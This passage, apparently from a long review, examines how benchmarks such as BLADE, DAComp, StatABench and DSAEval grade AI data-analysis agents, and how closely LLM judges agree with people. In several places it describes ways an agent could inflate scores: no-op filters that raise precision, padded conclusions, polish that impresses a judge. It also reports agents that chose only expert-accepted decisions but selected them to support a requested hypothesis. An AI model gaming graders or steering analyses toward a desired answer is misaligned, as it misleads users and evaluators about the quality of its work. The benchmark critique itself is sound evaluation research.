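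BLADE's three categories may also leave out an important kind of decision. In the AI analyses, the choice of how to estimate standard errors (which measure an estimate's uncertainty) accounted for the most variation in whether agents found support for the hypothesis. This is a correlation, since Balaji and colleagues didn't assign the choices at random. Still, BLADE defines a modelling decision as a type of model and a formula, so two agents could make the same listed decisions, calculate their standard errors differently and disagree about whether the effect is significant.

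### Listed decisions that don't fit together

An agent can combine individually justifiable decisions into a bad analysis. One BLADE question is how group size and location affect which group of capuchin monkeys wins a contest. GPT-4 wrote a model that included the size of one group, the size of its rival and the difference between the two. Each variable could be sensible on its own, but a regression can't separate their effects because the two sizes determine the difference exactly.

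The choice of model also depends on how the data was transformed. An analyst could add up each player's red cards over his career, or record whether he got a red card from a particular referee. An ordinary logistic regression suits the yes-or-no outcome but not the career total.

Gu and colleagues took account of this when they stored the experts' analyses. All the columns in a stored model must come from a single series of transformations, so the reference doesn't pair a model with data prepared for a different one. But an agent can still combine one expert's transformation with another's model, and a grader that checks them separately could give credit for both.

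### The cost of expert lists, and some alternatives

Building a decision set takes a lot of work. An analyst who covered all 12 datasets would have had to carry out 12 analyses, review those of colleagues, and label about 480 of GPT-4's suggestions. *TruthInsightBench* makes this objection to BLADE and several similar benchmarks, since every new dataset needs another set of expert judgements. Language models can do some of the work more cheaply. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on model calls to catalogue the 223 soccer analyses, but they still rely on people to decide which options are acceptable.

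Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept BLADE's questions but replaced its grader. In *Agentic-imodels*, they tested newer agents, including Claude Code and Codex, by having GPT-4o compare each analysis with the experts' and rate it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. These ratings aren't comparable with BLADE's original scores, and they can depend on the agent's conclusion, which BLADE deliberately doesn't grade. On a question about gender and mortgage approvals, one agent's average rating rose from 4.6 to 8.6 with new modelling tools. Singh and colleagues attribute such gains to a tool that revealed a small effect of gender.

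Other graders don't need a complete list of acceptable decisions. *DAComp* (2025) applies general principles of sound method when an agent takes an approach its designers didn't list. Bertran and colleagues used no list. They ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets and had another agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each one and judge whether it was valid. The agent passed 3,303 of them (67%), and those that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

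Such an auditor can approve decisions that nobody anticipated and detect when two choices conflict. But it replaces the judgement of 11 experts with that of one language model, which may favour analyses that resemble its own. It rejected 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's analyses, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models, though Sonnet's analyses may simply have been the best. Balaji and colleagues also point out that a single verdict on a whole analysis can reject much sound work because of one bad step.

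It is hard to tell why an agent made a choice, whether by auditing its analysis or by comparing it with a decision set. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to try different analyses until they found support for it. The second group reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. The instructions also shifted the results among analyses that passed the audit. An agent could therefore make only decisions that experts would accept, but select them to reach a desired answer.

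## Matching an agent's analysis to the BLADE decision set and scoring it

In BLADE's full-analysis task, an agent submits a list of conceptual variables, a transformation function and a model function. Each variable has a description, a role and the name of the column that represents it in the final data.

In a sample submission for the soccer question, the independent variable is the player's skin tone, the outcome is the number of red cards, and the only control is the number of games in which the player met the referee. Two agents can write very different code for the same analysis, so a program can't compare a submission with the decision set directly. GPT-4o first translates the code into a standard form.

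### From code to a graph

GPT-4o splits the transformation function into single steps. Each step is one of a fixed set of operations, such as deriving a new column, filtering rows, filling in missing values, grouping rows or summarising each group. The prompt includes an instruction not to add code that wasn't in the original.

A program then builds a graph that links each step to the columns it uses and changes. In Gu and colleagues' example from the soccer data, one step averages the two raters' skin-tone scores, and another calculates a column named "rpg" (probably red cards per game). A third filters the rows using both new columns, and later steps group the remaining rows and calculate a column of red cards. The filter has to come after the first two steps, but those don't depend on each other, so an agent can do them in either order and get the same graph.

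The decision set has a separate graph for each series of transformations the experts accepted, and the program compares the agent's graph with all of them.

Grading the code catches decisions that an agent makes but doesn't mention. Balaji and colleagues call these silent decisions and found them by comparing the code of soccer analyses with the written reports. But some decisions don't appear in the code either. For example, the formula interface of statsmodels, a popular Python library, drops rows with missing values by default. An agent that drops those rows in its transformation function can get credit for the step, but one that leaves it to the library gets none, even though both fit the same model to the same rows.

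### Identical values or similar steps

The program looks for matching transformations in two ways. The stricter one, value matching, compares column values. If a column in the agent's graph has the same values as one in an expert's graph, apart from tiny floating-point differences, every step that led to it counts as correct. In the soccer example, an agent that correctly calculates the red-card column gets credit for all five steps up to that point, even if it misses the sixth.

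This is a sensible way to give partial credit, because an agent would rarely get a whole column right by accident. The agent also doesn't have to take the same steps as the expert. However, the method gives credit to steps that do nothing. Every row of the soccer data describes a player and a referee who met at least once, so a filter that keeps rows with more than zero games removes nothing. If the agent applies this filter before a step that matches, the filter counts as a match too. An agent with one matching step out of two has a precision of 0.50, but adding two such filters before the matching step would raise it to 3/4, or 0.75.

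Value matching can also be too strict. Suppose an expert keeps rows where rpg is above 0.5 and an agent uses 0.45. If any row falls between the two cut-offs, the filtered tables differ, and so do most of the columns calculated from them. The agent still gets credit for the steps before the filter, but little or nothing for the rest.

Fuzzy graph matching is more lenient because it ignores the values and checks whether the agent applied the same kinds of operation to the same columns, in the same arrangement. Both filters apply the same steps to the same columns, so they match despite their different cut-offs.

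But the description of each step contains only the operation and its columns, so some mistakes also match an expert's step. A filter that keeps rows with rpg below 0.5 has the same description as one that keeps rows above it. An agent that multiplies height by weight matches an expert who calculates body mass index, because both derive a column from the same two inputs. Value matching would reject both mistakes, but it would also reject the harmless change in cutoff from 0.5 to 0.45.

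Neither method fully solves the problem of steps in a different order. Suppose an expert averages each player's skin-tone ratings and then drops players with no recorded position. Two agents also average the ratings but drop players with no recorded height, the first after averaging and the second before. Their final tables are identical. The first agent gets credit for averaging because, like the expert, it computes the averages for all players before dropping any. The second computes them only for the players who remain, so value matching fails. Fuzzy matching also fails, because the graph treats a filter as changing every column, which makes the averaging step depend on a filter that the expert didn't use. The second agent would get no credit for averaging unless another expert's graph started with the same filter.

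### Matching variables and models

GPT-4o compares the agent's list of conceptual variables with the experts' list by meaning, using the research question and a description of the data. It proposes pairs and rates each from 5 to 10, where 10 means the two variables are identical and 5 means they address a similar concept but analysts would measure them differently. Gu and colleagues don't give the lowest rating that counts as a match, although this threshold could greatly affect the scores.

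The two variables must also have the same role. An agent that lists a player's position as an independent variable doesn't match an expert who lists it as a control, even if both put it in the same regression and get the same coefficient for skin tone.

For statistical models, GPT-4o first turns the agent's code into a short description of the model and a list of the columns it uses. There are then two levels of matching:

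- Semantic matching compares only the type of model. A logistic regression matches a "binomial GLM with a logit link function", which is another name for the same thing, but doesn't match a linear regression. The prompt tells GPT-4o to ignore any mention of specific variables.
- Matching based on the conceptual model also compares the variables. The program traces each column in the model back to the idea it represents, then checks those ideas against the ones in the expert's model.

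At the first level, an agent can get credit for a logistic regression that controls for nothing. The second level is closer to what an analyst means by choosing the right model, but a fixed list can't cover many of the possibilities. Eight optional control variables can form 256 combinations, but BLADE lists only 41 models for the soccer question. If every variable has to match, which the paper doesn't specify, many sensible models will be missing from the list.

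Two of the authors checked a sample of GPT-4o's translations and matches and judged more than nine in ten correct.

### Average precision, coverage and F1

BLADE runs each agent many times on the same question. Let G be the decision set for one kind of decision, and let Rᵢ be the set of decisions the agent submits in run i. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of decisions in it.

- Precision for one run is |Rᵢ ∩ G| / |Rᵢ|, the share of the submitted decisions that match the set.
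- Average precision is the mean of this figure over all n runs: p = (1/n) × Σ |Rᵢ ∩ G| / |Rᵢ|.
- Coverage@k is |(R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ) ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the set that the agent reaches at least once in k randomly selected runs.
- F1 is 2 × p × coverage@k / (p + coverage@k).

BLADE uses a different denominator for model coverage because each run submits only one model. Ten runs can match at most ten of the 41 soccer models, or 24%, so BLADE divides by the smaller of |G| and k. Ten different matches then count as full coverage.

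Gu and colleagues calculate a single score by averaging precision and coverage across all datasets, computing an F1 for each of the three kinds of decision, and taking a weighted average of the F1s. Each kind is weighted by its number of decisions in the set, with models again capped at ten per dataset. The set has 246 transformations and 118 conceptual variables, and models can count for at most 120 across the 12 datasets, so transformations carry at least half of the weight in the final score. Because the score depends on which runs are included, the team resamples the runs 1,000 times and reports the average with a 95% confidence interval.

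A made-up example shows why the score needs both precision and coverage. Suppose the decision set for the soccer question contained only eight control variables: games, position, height, weight, age, goals, victories and yellow cards. Three agents each analyse the data three times.

- The cautious agent controls for games and position every time.
- The varied agent controls for games, position and height in its first run, games, weight and age in its second, and games, goals and victories in its third. Each run also includes one variable that isn't in the set.
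- The indiscriminate agent controls for 24 variables every time, including all eight in the set.

| Agent | Average precision | Coverage@3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Varied | 0.75 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.33 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 0.50 |

The cautious agent would rank first on precision alone, although it never considers six of the eight listed variables. Ranking by coverage alone would put the indiscriminate agent first, even though two-thirds of its choices are unlisted. The varied agent has the highest F1 because most of its choices are accepted and they cover most of the set.

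The ranking of the other two is less convincing, because the cautious agent gets the lower F1 even though most users would be better off with its analysis. That analysis is simple but contains nothing the experts would object to, while the indiscriminate agent may well be controlling for consequences of the red cards.

### Should an agent get credit for variety?

Gu and colleagues chose ten runs partly to resemble a project in which ten people analyse the same data. Coverage@10 is a good measure for someone who wants to know which approaches such a group would try.

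Most people run an agent only once per question, though, and for them variety between runs can be a drawback. If ten runs would produce ten different analyses, the user gets one of them by chance. The varied agent above would also include an unlisted control variable every time, while the cautious agent never would. Precision is more useful to these users because it measures how much of a typical analysis the experts would accept.

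A user who gets one safe analysis may still want to know whether other valid choices would have changed the answer. For this reason, Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, argue against training agents to converge on a single approach. The agents would then agree, but their conclusion could still depend on a choice they all shared.

Gao and Xiao's experiment also suggests that repeated runs are an inefficient way to find alternative valid analyses. They gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. Like human teams, the agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices, but they explored a narrower range of methods. Some of the variety came from using two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which differed systematically in the measures they tended to use. Reading one another's reviews barely changed the spread of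 the agents' estimates. The estimates moved much closer together only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, which Gao and Xiao attribute mostly to imitation.

A few decisions also mattered far more than the rest. For one hypothesis about trading volume, the choice between measuring volume in shares or in dollars explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year across all agents, but no more than 0.25 among agents that used the same measure. BLADE's coverage gives every decision equal weight, so an agent could match dozens of minor alternatives, miss the one that changes the answer, and still score well.

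Gao and Xiao therefore propose having one agent list the reasonable choices in a study and another reject the invalid ones before anyone sees the results. A third agent then runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks its work. They tried this on ten published studies, and it cost tens of dollars per study. A user would get one report showing how much the conclusion depends on the method, instead of relying on separate runs to differ by chance.

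BLADE can't properly reward an agent for reporting a main analysis and three good alternatives. Each submission has one model function, so the agent can get credit for only one model. It would do better on coverage by submitting one of the four at random each time, even though the full report would be more useful. The benchmark could fix this by accepting several models in one submission and scoring the main analysis separately from the alternatives.

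The score also depends on how random the model's output is. Gu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.8 to encourage diversity. Bertran and colleagues used 1.0 in their experiment for the same reason. At a temperature near zero, an agent that can produce many valid analyses might repeat the most likely one and look like an agent that can produce only that one.

### Results in 2024 and after

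Gu and colleagues tested nine models in a single-turn setting, where the model writes its whole analysis without seeing any results. They also tested five of these models as agents that could run code in a notebook for up to ten steps. They ran each model 40 times in the single-turn setting and each agent 20 times, and measured coverage over ten runs.

| Model | F1, single turn | F1, agent |
|---|---|---|
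| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama3 70B | 36.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 33.9 | – |
| Llama3 8B | 29.6 | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 16.8 | – |

GPT-4o had the highest score as an agent, but its confidence interval (43.0 to 46.3) overlaps with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single turn (42.6 to 44.9). Exploring the data raised coverage consistently, but the F1 of Claude and Gemini fell slightly, presumably because they lost precision.

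GPT-4o's sample analyses of the soccer question illustrate the difference in variety. All five single-turn samples used linear regression. Of the five agent samples, two used linear regression and the other three used Poisson, logistic and negative binomial models. Ten samples are too few to measure the difference, but the pattern is consistent with the agent's higher coverage.

Coverage was still low, below 27% for transformations and below 13% for statistical models, counting a statistical model as a match only if it had the right conceptual variables. Precision was below 60% and 35% respectively. These limits cap F1 at about 37 for transformations and 19 for statistical models, yet Claude's overall single-turn score was 43.9. Either the language models did much better on conceptual variables, or the overall score uses the more lenient kinds of matching. It is unclear from the formulas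 which kind counts, so a score in the forties doesn't mean that a language model made 40-odd percent of its decisions well.

Some low scores reflect failed code, because a run that crashed got zero precision and added nothing to coverage. GPT-4o wrote a non-empty analysis that ran without errors 96% of the time, compared with 73% for Mixtral and 65% for DeepSeek-Coder. In one crashed run, DeepSeek-Coder used a column that didn't exist. It had also removed every row without a red card, supposedly to avoid dividing by zero, which would have ruined the analysis even if the code had run.

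Other analyses ran but were very basic. GPT-3.5 tested whether having children reduces extramarital affairs using a model with no control variables. On a question about teachers' looks and the ratings students gave them, GPT-4 used the number of students but didn't calculate the share who had filled in the evaluation, which Gu and colleagues considered an important variable.

BLADE criticizes GPT-3.5 for using the formula "eval ~ beauty * gender", describing it as an interaction without main effects. This criticism seems mistaken, because the asterisk in statsmodels includes both main effects as well as the interaction, which makes the model a standard one. The criticism was part of an informal review and didn't affect the scores, but it shows that a human reader can misjudge valid code.

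Models that did better on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, generally did better on BLADE too, but the link was weaker for coverage than for precision. Gu and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for finding one correct solution, which may not teach them to produce several.

These models are more than two years old, and newer scores on the original F1 are hard to find. Singh and colleagues tested newer agents in May 2026, but scored them with GPT-4o's 1-to-10 ratings instead of F1. They used 13 datasets, one more than BLADE. The extra one is apparently the worked example about fertility and religiosity in BLADE's prompt. Each agent analysed each dataset three times, and GPT-4o rated every analysis three times.

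| Agent | Average rating, standard tools | Average rating, with new modelling tools |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 |
| GitHub Copilot (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 |
| GitHub Copilot (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 |

With standard tools, the ratings separate the agents clearly, but Codex has little room to improve, so this version may soon be too easy for the strongest agents. An agent that wrote the same excellent analysis three times would also get top marks. That suits a user who wants one good analysis, but this version drops BLADE's measure of whether an agent knows of any others.

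### What the agent concludes

BLADE does not grade how an agent interprets its results. The submission ends with the model function and has no place for a conclusion. Suppose two agents fit the same accepted logistic regression and get an odds ratio of 1.31 for skin tone, with a confidence interval that includes 1. They would get the same score even if one reported that the evidence is inconclusive and the other that referees are definitely biased.

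Gu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out interpretation is a limitation. They did so because interpretation is hard to capture cleanly and can depend on an analyst's subjective view of the problem. The omission does stop an agent from gaining points by guessing the published finding. But for a user who relies on the agent's written answer and may never look at the regression table, a misreading of the results is as harmful as a bad model.

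Bertran and colleagues have tried to grade this part. They required each AI analyst to state whether its analysis supported the hypothesis, and their AI auditor rated every run on 13 aspects of method, including whether the conclusion went beyond the evidence. Such a rating could catch the second agent's overstatement.

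## Rubrics for whole analysis reports: DAComp and StatABench

BLADE grades an agent's code but not the report that most users would read. Several recent benchmarks grade the whole report with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth points. An LLM judge decides which criteria the report meets.

*DAComp* (December 2025) has a separate rubric for each question, with acceptable methods and the numbers they should produce, while *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general criteria to every report.

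### Questions without a set method

Of the 210 tasks in *DAComp*, 100 are open-ended analyses of business and other data. The rest are about designing and building databases. An analysis task has about four tables and 85 columns on average, and the questions are of five kinds:

- Descriptive questions are about what happened, such as which product category grew fastest each year.
- Diagnostic questions are about causes, such as why sales in one category were so volatile.
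- Strategic questions are about what to do, such as which types of outlet a Coca-Cola sales leader should sign more contracts with.
- Pattern questions are about relationships, such as what affects the price of diamonds apart from their weight.
- Profiling questions are about groups, such as what a factory's best workers have in common.

The agent has to choose its own measures and methods, then write a report with charts and, where relevant, recommendations.

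### Several paths to the same points

Each rubric has four levels: requirements, standards, paths and items. A requirement is one main part of the question, and a standard is an analysis or conclusion needed to meet it. Each standard has one or more paths, which are different sound methods of meeting it. Each path has its own items, which carry the points. An average task has 5.7 standards and 12.7 paths, or just over two paths per standard.

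Rubric items reward completeness (taking the necessary steps), accuracy (getting the right results) and insightfulness (drawing reasonable conclusions). Accuracy carries 66% of the weight, insightfulness 20% and completeness 14%.

At least three annotators work on each question's rubric and settle their differences in discussion. They must run the full analysis themselves to calculate the values used in the accuracy items. When an agent submits a report, the judge chooses the best-matching path for each standard and applies only that path's items. The rubric score is the points awarded divided by the points available.

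One task is to compare a company's four regions by market penetration and profitability in its consumer, corporate and home-office markets. "Penetration" could mean a share of sales or a share of orders, so the rubric has a path for each. An agent might, for example, use sales, report the right figures and draw two conclusions from them.

| Item on the sales path | What the agent did | Points |
|---|---|---|
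| Define sales penetration and calculate it for each year and as a three-year average | Did all of this | 1 of 1 |
| Match the stored values, such as about 29.72% for consumers in the West | Reported 29.7%, and its other figures also match | 2 of 2 |
| Draw at least three valid conclusions about market position | Drew two | 0 of 1 |

The agent gets three of the four points. An exact-match grader with a stored share of orders would have given it none.

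Within a path, however, the accuracy item works much like a reference answer. Suppose the West's share of consumer sales was 28%, 29% and 32% in three successive years, and total consumer sales doubled in the last year. The average of the annual shares is 29.7%, but the West's share of all sales over the three years is 30.25%. An analyst could defend either as a three-year average. The item stores one value with no range around it, although annotators should avoid words like "approximately" under the benchmark's guidelines.

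The paths also don't give equal credit. The accuracy item for orders requires the agent to compare trends in orders with trends in sales, so an agent that analyses only orders can't get full marks. For profitability, a path that adjusts profit margins for risk is worth four points, while the path for ordinary margins appears to be worth only three. The question doesn't mention risk, so a correct answer to the question as written would lose a point.

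### Methods that nobody listed

The rubrics in *DAComp* check accuracy in three ways. If a result has one correct value, the item stores it. If analysts could derive the result in several equivalent ways, the item lists the necessary steps in pseudo-code. For the most open questions, the judge applies the general principles that the method should suit the problem, the agent should carry it out correctly, and the conclusions should follow from the evidence.

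The third approach can credit methods that are missing from the list. For example, a rubric for finding what drives an outcome might list only regression. The judge can still give points to an agent that instead combines many small decision trees and uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each variable contributes to a prediction.

The paper is less clear about how the judge should do this in practice. It prints instructions for unmatched methods only for its database-design tasks. In those tasks, the judge relies on its own expertise and can't award more than the best listed path would earn. The printed prompt for analysis tasks has the judge give a yes-or-no verdict on a single criterion.

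The team also checked reports from five language models and found that the listed paths covered every strategy in them. This makes the rubrics less likely to miss common approaches, but human analysts or newer agents may think of approaches that aren't listed.

### Comparing the report with five others

The rubric determines 60% of the final score. The other 40% comes from comparing the report with five baseline reports, which the team made by combining the outputs of several language models. The judge does this separately for readability, analytical depth and visualisation. If the report is better than G of the baselines, about the same as S and worse than B, the score is:

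max(0, G − B) / (G + S + B)

A report that beats three baselines, ties with one and loses to one gets (3 − 1) / 5, or 0.40. If it scored 0.40 on all three qualities and 0.75 on the rubric, its final score would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.61, or 61 out of 100.

A report that ties with all five baselines gets zero for this part, so a perfect analysis presented no better than the baselines would score only 60. Scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of baselines.

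Results from the Chinese version of the benchmark suggest that this part of the score is also less stable. The tasks are the same in both languages, and Kimi-K2's accuracy score was almost the same in each (33.56 in English and 33.54 in Chinese). But its score for analytical depth fell from 63.75 in English to 20.28 in Chinese, which contributed to a drop in its overall score from 41.89 to 31.22. Kimi-K2 may write shallower reports in Chinese, or the Chinese baselines may be better. The benchmark's scoring instructions, *DAComp-DA Evaluation*, list separate reference folders for the two languages.

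### Does the judge reward length and polish?

The comparison prompt is designed to reward some kinds of polish. For readability, the judge can add or subtract up to four points for how quickly readers can grasp the content, and the prompt gives bold and italic text as examples of what helps. Clear structure, such as subheadings, is worth up to two points, and concise language only one. For depth, looking at the problem from several angles is worth up to four. An agent could therefore gain more by adding another angle than it would lose by being wordy.

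The rubric can also reward length. An agent that lists ten conclusions is more likely to include three valid ones than an agent that lists four, and the printed rubric has no penalty for the other conclusions. The judge's instructions do allow negative points, for example when an agent makes up data.

The team behind *DAComp* ran three tests of the scoring, using 50 examples:

- They changed the rubric's share of the final score from 60% to 50%, 80% and 90%. The five models in the test stayed in the same order.
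- They replaced the usual judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with four others. Three produced the same ranking of seven models, and the fourth swapped two of them.
- They graded the same reports eight times. The standard deviation of each model's score was below 0.35 points.

The most direct way to measure the effect would be to make a report longer or better formatted while leaving its analysis unchanged, and none of these tests did that. The judges could agree with one another even if they all favoured polished reports.

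The first test shows how much the comparison contributes to the gaps between models. The scores of Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 spanned 5.5 points with the usual weights, but only 1.3 points when the rubric counted for 90%. The second test shows that the scores mean little unless the judge is named, since GPT-5 scored anywhere from 53.72 to 71.57 depending on which model graded it.

### How models score on DAComp

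| Model, using the benchmark's own agent | Accuracy | Analytical depth | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.81 | 76.80 | 50.84 |
| Kimi-K2 | 33.56 | 63.75 | 41.89 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 30.30 | 35.75 | 34.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.97 | 35.00 | 34.33 |
| o3 | 29.54 | 23.81 | 28.20 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3 had nearly the same accuracy score, but o3 scored 6.5 points lower overall because it did worse on everything else. Someone who mainly wants correct numbers might see little difference between them.

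The official *DAComp* leaderboard has only the scores from the paper, all for models released in 2025, which are now old. Scores on another benchmark suggest that current models would do considerably better. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on FDABench, which includes 218 report-writing tasks graded with a rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4.

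The same study gives a reason to be careful with items that reward an agent for taking the expected steps. When Sourati and colleagues had a planner divide the work among specialised agents, the three strongest models took more of those steps and their process scores rose by 11 points, but their accuracy fell by five. Completeness items in *DAComp* also reward steps, though they carry only 14% of the rubric's weight.

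### General criteria in StatABench

The open-ended half of StatABench has 30 projects from mathematical and statistical modelling contests. For each, the agent must clean the data, choose and fit models, interpret the results and write a structured report. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, has no reference answer or list of methods.

Zhu and colleagues describe four dimensions of quality. One of them has four parts that are scored separately, so each report gets seven scores. They tested two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V3.

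| Score | What the judge looks for | MathModelAgent | LLM-MM-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coherency | Problem, assumptions, model, solution and analysis are all present and sound | 71.50 | 34.00 |
| Modelling groundedness | The model has a basis in statistical theory and passes suitable checks | 52.50 | 59.00 |
| Data groundedness | The data is real, clean, connected to the model and used to test it | 56.50 | 39.50 |
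| Analysis groundedness | Statistical evidence supports the claims, and the report examines them critically | 70.00 | 59.00 |
| Innovativeness | The methods or framing are original | 14.50 | 65.50 |
| Practicality and scientific validity | The assumptions are reasonable and the model suits the problem | 91.00 | 69.00 |
| Result interpretation and bias analysis | The results are clear, and the report deals with possible biases | 77.00 | 54.00 |
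| Average | | 61.86 | 54.29 |

For each of the first five scores, the judge is told to be extremely critical and rates five aspects of the report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For the last two, it uses scales from 1 to 10 without that instruction, which may be why MathModelAgent did so well on them. The agent's 91 for practicality and 56.50 for data groundedness therefore don't show that it was better at practicality.

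The final score is the plain average of all seven scores, so the four parts of methodological quality make up 57% of it. If the four main dimensions counted equally, MathModelAgent would score 72.0 and LLM-MM-Agent 53.2, widening the gap from under eight points to almost 19.

A more basic weakness of the data groundedness score is that the judge reads only the report. Suppose an agent analysing the red-card question writes that it dropped players without skin-tone ratings and found an odds ratio of 1.31. The judge can assess whether this sounds reasonable and is well explained, but it can't check whether the agent dropped those players or calculated that number. In *DAComp*, the judge at least has stored values to compare with, and the scoring software also takes a log of the agent's work as input.

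The innovativeness score can penalise valid choices. The judge's prompt gives unmodified linear regression as an example of what should score zero for methodological innovation. But linear regression is often the right choice, and a user who wants a reliable answer has little reason to prefer an original method.

Zhu and colleagues attribute MathModelAgent's high score for structure and low score for innovativeness partly to its rigid report template. This suggests that form affects scores, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the two agents also analyse the data differently. The paper doesn't test length or formatting separately either. It reports that the judge gave a stronger model higher scores than a weaker one on all seven measures (p = 0.016), but only on three tasks. This is a minimal check, since a judge swayed by fluent writing would probably also score the stronger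 model higher.

StatABench has no published open-ended scores for newer models. On its 404 closed questions, the best model was GPT-5.1, with 68.6%.

### Rubrics compared with decision sets

*DSAEval* (2026) takes a third approach, giving the judge a "soft" reference answer for each of its 641 problems. Language models wrote these answers from published notebooks and textbooks, and human experts checked them. The judge compares the agent's work with the reference answer but is told to accept different solutions if their methods are valid or better. Reasoning and code each count for 30% of the score and the result for 40%. The judge assesses the reasoning independently of the final numbers, so an agent can get credit for a sound method even if its answer differs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 8.16 out of 10, followed by MiMo-V2-Pro with 7.91 and GPT-5.2 with 7.71.

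| Benchmark | What the designers prepare | What happens to a valid method they didn't list |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE | A set of acceptable decisions for each question | It lowers the agent's precision |
| *DAComp* | Paths, items and values for each question | The judge can credit it on general principles |
| *DSAEval* | One soft reference answer for each problem | The judge should accept it if it is valid |
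| StatABench, by Zhu and colleagues | General criteria for all reports | It gets credit if the report persuades the judge |

A rubric can grade parts of an analysis that a decision set leaves out. For the red-card question, one item could deduct points for a conclusion that overstates the evidence. Another could require the agent to control for plausible alternative explanations and explain its choices. This second item would accept many sets of control variables, including ones nobody had listed.

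But an item like that leaves the hardest decisions to the judge. For example, the judge would have to settle the soccer teams' dispute over league and club again for every report, and might decide differently each time or accept whatever the agent explained most confidently. With a decision set, experts settle such disputes before any agent takes the test, and other researchers can inspect the list and object to it.

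Unlike BLADE, a rubric usually ignores an extra control variable unless an item forbids it. This avoids penalizing a good choice that the experts missed, but it also lets an agent add variables indiscriminately without losing credit. The judge in *DAComp* applies only one path per standard, so an agent that measures penetration by both sales and orders may get no more credit than one that uses sales alone, even though reporting both would show whether the choice affects the conclusion.

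## How closely automated judges agree with people

All four of the 2024 benchmarks use a language model for some part of their grading, and rubric-based benchmarks leave most of the grading to one. Researchers check these models by comparing their output with human judgements. Published agreement ranges from 67% to 100%, but much of that variation comes from differences in what people checked and how.

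### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be high even for a useless judge if most items deserve the same verdict. For example, if an expert and an LLM judge each accept 20 of 100 answers, and the judge picks its 20 at random, they will still agree on about 68 answers on average.

| | Expert: right | Expert: wrong | Total |
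|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: wrong | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judge and the expert both accept 15 of the 100 answers and both reject 75, so raw agreement is 90%. But a judge that rejected every answer without reading it would still agree with the expert 80% of the time.

Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders kept their overall acceptance rates but gave their verdicts independently. In the example, they would both accept an answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both reject it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1.

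Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are right. If half had been right, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which way the judge errs. The judge in the table rejects five of the 20 right answers (25%) but accepts only five of the 80 wrong ones (6%), so it would underrate a strong agent much more than a weak one.

Kappa has several versions. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more graders. Weighted kappa is for rating scales and gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

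### What each benchmark checked

| Benchmark | What people checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiAgent-DABench, pilot | GPT-4's ratings of open answers, from 0 to 3 | 119 questions | Same rating as the experts 66.9% of the time |
| InfiAgent-DABench, final version | GPT-3.5's reformatting of answers | 50 responses | No errors |
| DSBench | GPT-4o's right-or-wrong verdicts | 100 answers from GPT-3.5 | All confirmed |
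| DiscoveryBench, 2025 version | Each step of the hypothesis match score (HMS) | 200 examples | 94% to 99% correct, depending on the step |
| DiscoveryBench, 2025 version | Which of two hypotheses the HMS ranks higher | 100 pairs | Same as the human ranking 95% of the time |
| BLADE | GPT-4o's translations of code and its matches | 615 outputs | 92% to 97% correct, depending on the step |
| DAComp and StatABench | Rubric-based grading | – | Average kappas of 0.41 and 0.51 |

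The judges can't be ranked from these results, partly because they did different tasks. Deciding whether "$1.25 million" means the same as "$1,250,000" is much easier than deciding how well a report supports its conclusions, so a judge that did the first task perfectly might do the second badly.

The measures differ too. A kappa of 0.41 on yes-or-no criteria corresponds to raw agreement of about 71% if both graders pass half of the items, but about 89% if both pass 90% of them. Raw agreement for the studies in the last row could therefore be not far below BLADE's figures, or well below them.

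The human checks also used different methods. In the InfiAgent-DABench pilot, experts rated the answers themselves. For DSBench, people checked whether GPT-4o's verdicts were right, and BLADE's reviewers also started from the model's output. People who have seen a plausible verdict may accept it in doubtful cases they would have decided differently on their own, which would make agreement look higher.

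### Ratings on a four-level scale

For their pilot, Hu and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DAAgent-34B, a model they had trained for data analysis. The experts and GPT-4 then rated each answer on the same scale:

- 0: didn't solve the problem, or barely addressed it
- 1: partly solved it
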